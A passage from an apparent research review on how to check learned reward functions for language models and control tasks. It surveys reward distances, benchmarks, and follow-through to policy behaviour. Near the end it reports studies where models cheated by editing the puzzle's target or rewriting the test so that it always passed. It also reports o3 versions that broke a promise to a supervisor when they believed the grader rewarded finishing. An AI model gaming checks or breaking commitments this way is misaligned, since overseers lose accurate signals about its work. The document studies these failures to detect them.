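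Gleave and colleagues recommend checking a reward on a wide range of plausible transitions. They also note that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, can predict only what happens on the transitions it visits.

Since training pushes a policy towards transitions the reward overrates, a checker can use the policy's transitions as the coverage distribution. Tien and colleagues calculated EPIC distances for rewards trained on faulty comparisons. On the data used to train the rewards, these rewards seemed closer to the true reward than rewards trained on error-free comparisons. On the states and actions that policies encountered during training, they were farther from it. Measuring the distance on a trained policy's rollouts takes more computation, because the policy must be trained first, but it tests the reward where its errors affect that policy.

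### Transitions that cannot happen

Even with good coverage, EPIC can give a poor score to a reward that works. The averages in its second step combine states at random, whether or not an agent could get from one to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward was never trained on a transition like this, so its value there is likely to be arbitrary, and the averages spread that error to transitions that can happen.

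Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to predict where each action would lead, and averages mainly over those next states. One of its terms still pairs a state reachable from $s$ with a state reachable from $s'$. That transition may be impossible, but the two states are at least close together. The model can be a neural network, and in most of their tests a learned model gave almost the same distances as an accurate one.

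Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to avoid moving balls on its way to a goal, and in Reacher, a robot arm task. One of their rewards was correct (apart from shaping) for every possible transition and random for every impossible one. These are the results with random coverage:

| Environment and reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
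| Bouncing Balls: true reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls: random if impossible | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls: regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls: comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: true reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher: random if impossible | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

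In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gave large distances to three rewards that trained good policies. Wulfe and colleagues had chosen the network's inputs to make this problem likely, so the Reacher results are more persuasive. In Reacher, EPIC put the comparison reward closer to the true reward than it put the regression reward, although policies trained on the comparison reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly, but the gap between its distances, 0.050 and 0.064, was small for such a large difference in returns. A checker who saw only the comparison reward's 0.064 would have had little reason to worry.

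Whether EPIC's high distances are false alarms depends on how the environment might change later. EPIC includes impossible transitions because a new environment could make them possible. DARD assumes the environment will work in roughly the same way, so it protects less against such changes. DARD also does poorly in environments like PointMaze, where all the transitions near a given state have almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. EPIC did well in PointMaze.

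*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises a more theoretical objection to EPIC and DARD. EPIC's regret bound depends on the size of the rewards, but it should depend on how much return an agent can gain or lose. If every policy earns between 100 and 101, a regret of 1 is the worst possible, yet it looks negligible next to a very large reward. DARD has no proven regret bound. The STARC distances ignore shaping, scale and how reward is divided between chance outcomes, so they are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For a given finite environment, they bound worst-case regret from above and below. A large distance therefore proves that the learned reward ranks some policy above a substantially better one, though training might never produce the worse policy.

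Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. STARC is clearly better, but it still leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. In Reacher, where they had to estimate the distance from samples, the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, although the correct value was 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71, so the estimates could be used to rank rewards but not to judge one on its own.

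STARC also takes a lot of computation in large environments, because its main version requires calculating the return some fixed policy would earn from every state. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances are supposed to avoid.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also identify a problem with EPIC and DARD when the rewards are known only for recorded transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. In a small test with eight states, they applied EPIC's second step to rewards that differed only by shaping, so the results should have been identical. The results were identical when every transition was present, but had a standard deviation of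 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own distance, SRRD, averages over the transitions in the sample and adds further terms to cancel most of the remaining shaping. When they allowed only moves to neighbouring squares in a larger grid, EPIC did hardly better than comparing the raw rewards, while SRRD did much better.

A learned reward doesn't have this gap, because a checker can run the network on any transition. Values are more likely to be missing from whatever the checker compares the reward with.

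### The need for a reference reward

EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD all measure the distance between two rewards, so using them to check a learned reward requires another reward that the checker already trusts. But someone who had the true reward for a real task could train the agent on it directly.

One of the two substitutes Gleave and colleagues suggest for the true reward is a proxy reward learned from an unusually large set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. Establishing the 0.05 is difficult because it requires at least some access to the true reward.

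The other suggestion is to train several rewards with different methods or data and measure the distances between them. If most of them cluster, they are more likely to be right, because different methods led to the same answer. This works only if the methods don't share a mistake. Tien and colleagues' feeding data nearly always showed the spoon approaching from the front, so several methods could have learned the same signed difference from it. The rewards would then have clustered tightly, and a robot trained on any of them could still have moved the spoon behind the person's head.

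## Do faults found in a reward show up in behaviour? Language models

Developers usually inspect a language-model reward with a benchmark, which counts how often the reward model gives the best response the highest score. This requires responses of known quality but, unlike the distances used for games and control tasks, no trusted reward to compare against. The benchmark helps developers choose a reward model only if reward models that do better on it train better policies.

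In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether faults found in a reward model show up in behaviour. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling, in which each model picked the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

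They then trained the same small model on 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 across nine tests of ability.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
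| Matched, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, but trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The last two columns average different tasks, so a best-of-16 result cannot be compared with a PPO result.)

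The nine matched reward models were built on versions of Tulu 3 8B, and their training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. Their benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained on them differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, near the bottom of the group. The correlation between reward model score and policy score is about −0.26, which is no evidence of a relationship in either direction with so few models.

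The benchmark did identify the three reward models trained on flipped preferences. Adding them to the other nine raises the correlation to almost 0.9, so a few terrible reward models can make a benchmark look very good at predicting policies even if it can't rank the decent ones.

The narrow range of PPO results may have more to do with the policy than with the rewards. The Tulu developers had already trained the same model by direct preference optimization, and it scored 60.3, which may be close to the highest score such a model can reach with preference data. The tests also measure abilities such as mathematics and coding, so a reward that taught the policy to flatter users might not lower the average. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that began exploiting its reward later in training would have lost no points.

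### A reward from the wrong family

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling. But in PPO they trained worse policies than any other reward model whose preferences had not been flipped. One of these policies scored 54.5, hardly better than before training.

The mismatch was quite small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues left out reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy, so they did not test PPO on a reward from a more distant family. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for departing from the reference policy. They also found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own family, but they did not test whether this caused the poor results.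 They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, rather than using the reward model itself.

The 54.5 has two possible explanations. The reward may have misled the policy almost immediately, in which case the best checkpoint would be a very early one. Or the policy may have hardly changed, which can happen even if the reward ranks every response correctly. A plot of the learned reward during training would help distinguish the two, because the reward would rise in the first case and stay nearly flat in the second.

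### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks responses. The size of the gaps between rewards also affects reinforcement learning, but only for responses that the policy actually gives.

Take a simple policy that stores one adjustable number for each response. Ignoring the penalty for departing from the reference policy, training changes the number for response $y$ at a rate of

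$$\pi(y)\left(R(y) - \bar R\right),$$

where $\bar R$ is the policy's average reward. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them and the policy barely moves.

For example, suppose A is the best response to a prompt, followed by B, C and D:

| Response | Policy's probability | Accurate reward | Inaccurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
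| B | 49.5% | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 49.5% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| D (gibberish) | almost 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The first reward ranks all six pairs correctly, and the second only the three that include A. But the average reward is about 0.985 under the accurate reward and 0.06 under the inaccurate one, so the inaccurate reward initially pushes the policy towards A about 63 times as hard. Both rewards already run from 0 to 1, so putting them on the same scale would not change this. The accurate reward uses nearly all of its range to separate gibberish from everything else, and this policy never produces gibberish.

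Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between a response's reward and $\bar R$, over responses sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. (Best-of-N has no such problem, because it uses only the order.)

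The main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. It tested five reward models trained on different mixtures of comparisons, and a sixth made by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. The sixth was 100% accurate, but its variance was only 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly when trained on it than on the less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward.

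After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could start to fall.

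A poor policy can therefore make a sound reward look faulty. The same reward may also suit one policy and not another, because it can separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several starting policies, and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. A wide spread of rewards isn't enough, though, if the reward model is inaccurate. Of the four, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in learned reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

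A developer can estimate the variance before training by scoring a few samples per prompt from the starting policy. The variance might explain the poor results of the Llama-based rewards, but Malik and colleagues did not report it.

### Checking the reasons as well as the choice

A reward model can pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A reward model that prefers the sympathetic reply because bullet points are easy to read is counted as correct, but a policy trained on it may learn to write bullet points.

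Generative reward models write out their reasons, which an inspector can check. Lai and colleagues calculated a *fidelity score*, the share of cases in which a reward model both picked the right response and gave the right reason. Two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a wrong reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, so their fidelity scores were 30.6% and 44.5%.

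The researchers then trained a policy with each reward model, starting from Qwen3-8B. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and conversation, while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

They then compared accuracy and fidelity as predictors of the policy's average score, using three benchmarks. PPE-Preference consists of the human votes that Frick and colleagues collected. The last two columns below show the correlations without RRM-32B, recalculated from the published scores of the other reward models.

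| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity predicts better in every row, but much of its advantage comes from one reward model. The original correlations apparently rest on seven reward models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The seven also vary little, since six are Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B or versions of these that the researchers trained.

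Those trained versions provide better evidence than the correlations. Lai and colleagues trained some reward models only to pick the right response, and others on the same data to pick it for the right reason. Checking the reasons raised the policy's average score from 57.6 to 59.7 with the smaller model and from 59.4 to 61.7 with the larger one. Smaller differences in fidelity may not matter much to the policy's performance. Training Qwen3-14B only to pick the right response lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained on it did slightly better than the one trained on the original model (59.4 against 59.1).

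What counts as the right reason is also debatable. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators, but on only 53 examples, all from one reward model. A valid reason that was missing from Gemini's reference reasons could count as wrong. The reason a reward model writes also may not be what determined its choice. The method doesn't work for ordinary reward models, which give no reasons.

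### A benchmark on the same subject as the task

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, got a much better prediction from accuracy alone. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts on everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms across ten cultures, with each culture's prompts written in its own language. As in RewardBench 2, the reward model picks one of four responses. The researchers produced the wrong responses by giving language models reference material that did not match the prompt's culture.

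They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train policies on 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested the policies on three sets of questions about different cultures. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench, accounted for less than 10%.

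The comparison is somewhat unfair to M-RewardBench, which tests general abilities in many languages rather than cultural knowledge. The result is better evidence that a benchmark should cover the same subject as the policy's eventual task. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write or translate many of the benchmark's prompts and to grade two of the three final tests, so any bias in GPT-4o could have strengthened the correlation. Seventeen reward models is a better sample than seven, but all the policies started from the same model.

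This result is hard to reconcile with the RewardBench 2 experiments. The 17 reward models there were built on various base models, so mismatches with the policy should have weakened the correlation, but the correlation was still strong. Perhaps the reward models differed so much in cultural knowledge that the mismatch mattered less.

The researchers also ran a kind of paired probe on ten reward models. In 300 Arabic, Chinese and Spanish examples, they changed either the cultural fact in a response or something superficial, such as its wording or language. The reward models with the highest CARB scores reacted strongly to changed facts and weakly to superficial changes, while the others did the opposite. Accuracy and sound reasons therefore went together on this benchmark, whereas RRM-32B had only one of the two.

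### A planted preference that barely reached the policy

Benchmarks and policies both combine many faults into one number, so it is clearer to follow a single known fault from the reward to the policy. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted such a fault as a way to detect whether a company secretly trains on its customers' documents. In 1% of the training examples, they put a marker in the document and made the feedback slightly favour answers containing a particular string, such as a row of emoji or random capital letters.

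The reward model learned the preference. It scored an answer with the string 0.48 higher if the document contained the marker on a question-answering dataset, and 0.53 higher on a dataset of meeting summaries. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log-probability of the string by only about 0.08 and 0.12, making the string about 8% and 13% more likely.

Chen and colleagues divide the policy figures by the reward figures and conclude that about 17% to 23% of the preference passed from the reward to the policy. This percentage doesn't mean much, because it divides a difference in log-probabilities, such as 0.08, by a difference in reward scores, such as 0.48. Doubling both the reward scores and the penalty strength $\beta$ would halve the percentage without changing the optimal policy.

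Dividing a reward difference by the penalty strength $\beta$ gives the log-probability difference under the optimal policy, which allows a fairer comparison. The larger of the two values of $\beta$ that Chen and colleagues used was 0.04. If the marker changed nothing else, a reward difference of 0.48 should then raise the log-probability by 12, making the string about 160,000 times more likely. They suggest that the penalty weakened the preference, but the penalty alone would have left a far larger effect than 8%. Training evidently stopped far short of the optimum. It ran for one epoch, and a policy that rarely produces a string gets few chances to learn that the string earns a higher reward.

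Someone reading this policy's responses would almost certainly miss the preference. The researchers knew both the marker and the string, and still could detect the preference only by comparing exact probabilities across many documents. They trained 100 policies on each dataset, half of them with access to the marked documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the clean policies, their test detected 67% of the others on question answering and 60% on summaries. The experiments used small models and a deliberately mild bias in the feedback. The reward model's fault was large, and whether it would stay harmless depends on how much more training is done on that reward.

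### A bias that the reward did not have

A policy's bias can also grow under reward models that don't share it, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer to any prompt containing the words "can you". About half were good answers that mentioned "AI", often for no reason, and the rest were poor answers that didn't mention it.

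Four public reward models scored pairs of answers with similar content, where only one answer in each pair mentioned "AI". All four gave a higher score to the answer without it. But when the same reward models picked the best of several answers sampled from the policy, the chosen answers mentioned "AI" more often as the number of samples grew.

Suppose good answers are worth 2 and poor ones 1, and the reward model subtracts 0.2 for an unnecessary mention of "AI". If all of the policy's good answers contain such a mention and none of its poor ones do, the good answers score 1.8 and the poor ones 1. If half of its answers are good, best-of-4 picks a poor one only when all four are poor, which happens one time in 16. Mentions of "AI" therefore rise from 50% to about 94%, even though the reward model penalizes them.

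Hahm and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons between this policy's answers. The annotator, GPT-4.1, judged helpfulness and harmlessness, and a separate test showed that it did not favour the keyword. The reward model still learned to favour it, preferring the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of matched pairs. Further experiments with policies that had no link between the keyword and quality make it possible to separate the reward's bias from the policy's. The percentages below are the share of answers that mention "AI".

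| | Keyword unrelated to quality | Answers with the keyword are better |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward prefers the keyword** | PPO: 10.0% to 21.4% and 11.0% to 15.0%, in two models | PPO: 19.4% to nearly 100%. Best-of-16: 20% to 60% |
| **Reward does not prefer it** | From best-of-4 to best-of-16: 15.6% to 13.4% and 17.6% to 14.8%, in two models | Best-of-N: rises with N under all four public reward models |

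A biased reward had a fairly modest effect on policies that started without the link. However, these figures come from the checkpoint with the best answers, and the models differ from the one in the right-hand column. The largest increase came when both the reward and the policy were biased. The researchers didn't run PPO on the four public reward models, so it isn't clear how much an unbiased reward would shift the bias in training.

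They built the link between keyword and quality on purpose, and whether ordinary training produces such links is an open question. Even when answers mentioning "AI" were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 with a reward model trained on the policy's comparisons raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when answers with and without the keyword were equally good.

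A checker who saw only the biased outputs would probably blame the reward model, but replacing it with any of the other three would not have helped. Running only the paired probe would have led the checker to approve all four reward models and not expect the biased outputs. Scoring the policy's own answers would have revealed the problem, because on average the reward models gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned "AI". Together, these scores and the paired probe suggest that the problem is in the policy, which needs to learn to give good answers without the keyword.

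## What a well-behaved policy can conceal

The keyword experiments produced bad behaviour under reward models that did not favour it. A policy can also behave well even though its reward is badly wrong. It may never visit the situations where the reward is wrong, it may not be capable enough to exploit the error, or it may have learned to pursue something other than the reward.

### Staying close to the training data

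When a policy and its reward function are trained together, the policy produces the clips that the reward function learns from. As the policy improves, most of those clips show good behaviour, so the reward function learns little about bad behaviour. The original policy no longer needs that information, but a new policy trained on the same reward function does, because it starts out acting almost at random.

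McKinney and colleagues studied this problem in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forward without wasting effort. A program used the true reward to make 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, and the policy trained on the current learned reward between rounds. They varied the total amount of this training, up to 8 million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each amount, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new policies on each.

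More training between rounds made the co-trained policies better and the retrained ones worse, so a developer who judged the rewards by their co-trained policies would have picked the worst rewards. In an 8-million-step run, nearly all the clips in the comparisons had a high true reward, while the clips from a 1-million-step run ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward trained on the longer run's clips learns to score good running but not the earlier stages a new policy goes through, though they didn't test this explanation separately. The task was simple enough to learn, since the true reward is a weighted combination of speed and effort.

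Their second experiment shows such a fault. A 20-by-20 grid has an inside room and an outside room with a narrow gap between them, and the agent should stay inside. The co-trained policy stayed inside, so the reward network got little data about the outside room and gave some squares there very high values. Some of the policies retrained on these rewards did much better than the co-trained ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

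Averaging five reward networks removed the failures. Every retrained policy then did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart, although the co-trained policies had hardly changed. A simplified calculation shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose the outside room has 200 squares, the network's errors there are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a square becomes more attractive than the inside room if its error exceeds 2. With one network, there is a 99% chance that at least one square is more attractive than the inside room. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to less than one in a thousand. Real networks share some of their errors, so the benefit would usually be smaller.

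Direct inspection would have caught this fault, because the high values outside were plain to see when the researchers plotted the learned reward for every square. Nobody can plot every state of HalfCheetah, but an inspector could use the learned reward to score recordings of clumsy and half-trained robots, since a new policy moves like them at first. The inspector could also check whether the comparisons included any such recordings, without running the reward.

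Inspecting the reward can also raise false alarms. In a smaller grid with a single room, McKinney and colleagues found that the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 training steps, even though retrained policies continued to do well.

In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues tested two AIRL rewards whose co-trained policies performed well but whose retrained policies performed badly. Without any retraining, EPIC would have shown that both rewards were bad, even on transitions from an expert. The distances on those transitions correspond to correlations with the true reward of about 0.46 and −0.73.

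Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable along the co-trained policies' own paths. If so, those correlations are surprisingly low, because an expert would presumably take similar paths. Perhaps the co-trained policies learned their good behaviour from earlier versions of the rewards, in which case their rollouts reveal even less about the finished versions.

None of this matters to someone who needs only the co-trained policy in the environment where it trained. McKinney and colleagues point out that they can keep the policy and discard the reward. They argue that a method evaluated only by how that policy performs there shouldn't count as learning a reward function.

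Retraining failures can sometimes be avoided. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. One trajectory in each pair comes from a policy trained on the current reward and the other from a separate reference policy, so the data always include some behaviour that the current policy wouldn't produce. When the flawed reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. This targets overrated behaviour, which is what a new policy would exploit.

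Policies retrained on these repaired rewards did well, although the averages come from only three random seeds. Longer training did no harm in traffic control and helped in pandemic policy. It caused trouble only in the glucose task, where the repair process had collected comparisons only of behaviour that shorter training could find.

An inspector might have missed the remaining fault in the glucose reward for the same reason. The original error was to favour cheap treatment over the patient's health. An inspector could easily have tested for that by comparing the reward's scores for a cheap treatment that fails and an expensive one that works. But it isn't clear that the longer training exploited the same error.

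### Too weak to exploit the error

A policy can also visit the right situations without finding the behaviour that the reward overrates. The classic evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who, as described earlier, saw true reward drop suddenly as policy networks grew.

Besides an agent's size, its training time and the precision of its controls can affect how much true reward it earns when trained on a flawed reward. Training an agent for longer on a flawed reward for an Atari game first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one. A reward that passes with one agent can therefore fail with an agent of the same size that has more precise controls.

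Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the pandemic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

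A correlation check probably wouldn't have worked better than watching the policy, since most of the flawed rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. The correlation was lower on rollouts from the trained policy than on rollouts from early in training, but usually still high. So a flawed reward can pass inspection even on the policy's own rollouts if the inspector looks only at the overall correlation.

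A well-chosen pair of inputs would have exposed the flaw in the traffic reward, which was higher when average speed was higher. Suppose 20 cars are on the main road and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 30 and the average is 28.6. The reward is therefore higher when one driver is stuck forever. The inspector has to think of this case, but doesn't need a policy capable of finding it.

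Later work with language models suggests that whether a model finds an exploit depends on much more than its size. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on the same flawed reward. The models had to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model received one file containing the puzzle and another containing a test of the answer, and it could edit both. The reward was a program that checked only whether the test passed.

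Two of the eight models learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzle, so a developer who had tried the reward on any of them would have approved it. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not.

The researchers then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by another model, o4-mini, before repeating the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated but were in the data because the researchers had kept every solution that passed the flawed test, as developers commonly do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now cheated 96% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

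The two Qwen models also cheated differently. The smaller one changed the target to a number it could reach, and the larger one rewrote the test so that it always passed. A developer who saw only the smaller model's method might have protected the puzzle file and left the test file editable. Inspecting the reward directly would have exposed both flaws quickly, because an inspector can edit each file by hand and check whether the function still gives a reward.

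Other studies also give mixed evidence on size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in its coding environment, below which models did not visibly hack the reward. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend when it compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. This contradicts Pan and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because they trained agents of different sizes on one reward, while *SpecBench* compared finished models. A stronger model may do better on the hidden tests simply because it writes better code.

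The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about model size from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and tasks. It gives more weight to a comparison within one family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tests in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and a variant with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

A policy can also look well-behaved because it has not yet found an exploit that works. In Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models tried to cheat, failed, spent about 15 training steps attempting honest solutions, and then found a way of cheating that worked. *SimHack* (2026) notes that repeated runs of one training recipe can begin hacking at different times. Some exploits are so rare that training may never sample them, like the one-in-a-million response discussed earlier.

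### Learning something other than the reward

All these explanations assume that the policy is trying to increase its reward. But training only selects policies for earning a high reward, and a policy can do that while pursuing a different goal. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when the policy competently pursues that goal in a new environment where doing so no longer earns a high reward.

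Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

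A success rate can hide this failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but the baseline for hitting the coin in passing was 55.50%.

The reward in these experiments was correct, so blaming it for the agent's behaviour would be a false alarm. To see how the same effect can produce a false pass, suppose that a faulty reward pays 10 for reaching the end of the level:

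| Situation | Correct reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, agent reaches it | 10 | 10 |
| Coin in the middle, agent touches it | 10 | 0 |
| Coin in the middle, agent skips it and reaches the end | 0 | 10 |

The training levels include only the situation in the top row. The two reward functions therefore return the same values at the same moments throughout training, and with the same random seed they produce exactly the same policy. No test of that policy, in any environment, can reveal which reward function trained it. An inspector could find out by running the reward function on either of the other two situations.

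A wrong reward can go undetected even when the policy is tested in a new environment. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find yellow diagonal lines in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If people wanted yellow objects but the learned reward function gave reward for reaching diagonal lines of any colour, this agent would still do what people want in most of the new mazes, because it happened to learn about colour instead of shape. A new agent trained on the same reward in mazes with lines and gems of both colours would presumably learn to collect red lines.

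More varied training makes the policy better evidence about the reward. Langosco and colleagues' agents became much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere.

An inspector who looks inside the agent also has to choose carefully which part to examine. Many agents, including this one, have a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to those values. Anyone who mistook the critic for a copy of the reward would conclude that the reward was wrong. The critic didn't match the policy either. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, but when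 the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 trials in which it got that far.

### When a model pursues the grader's approval

A language model can also learn about the process that scores it. Its behaviour may then depend on what it believes the *grader* (such as a reward model or a set of tests) rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that shares the developers' aims.

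The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents covered the leaders as well because a well-meaning model that read only about the grader might have inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

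They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
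|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, believing that the grader rewards finishing doubled the odds of a broken promise; in the late version, it multiplied them by about 68.

Both copies of the late version had the same reinforcement learning with the same rewards, and the difference between them came from the documents. A checker who saw only the copy that broke its promise 9% of the time might conclude that the rewards had favoured honesty, and one who saw only the other copy might conclude the opposite, but neither conclusion would be justified. The formula for recovering a reward from a language model's probabilities would fail in the same way, giving a different reward for each copy.

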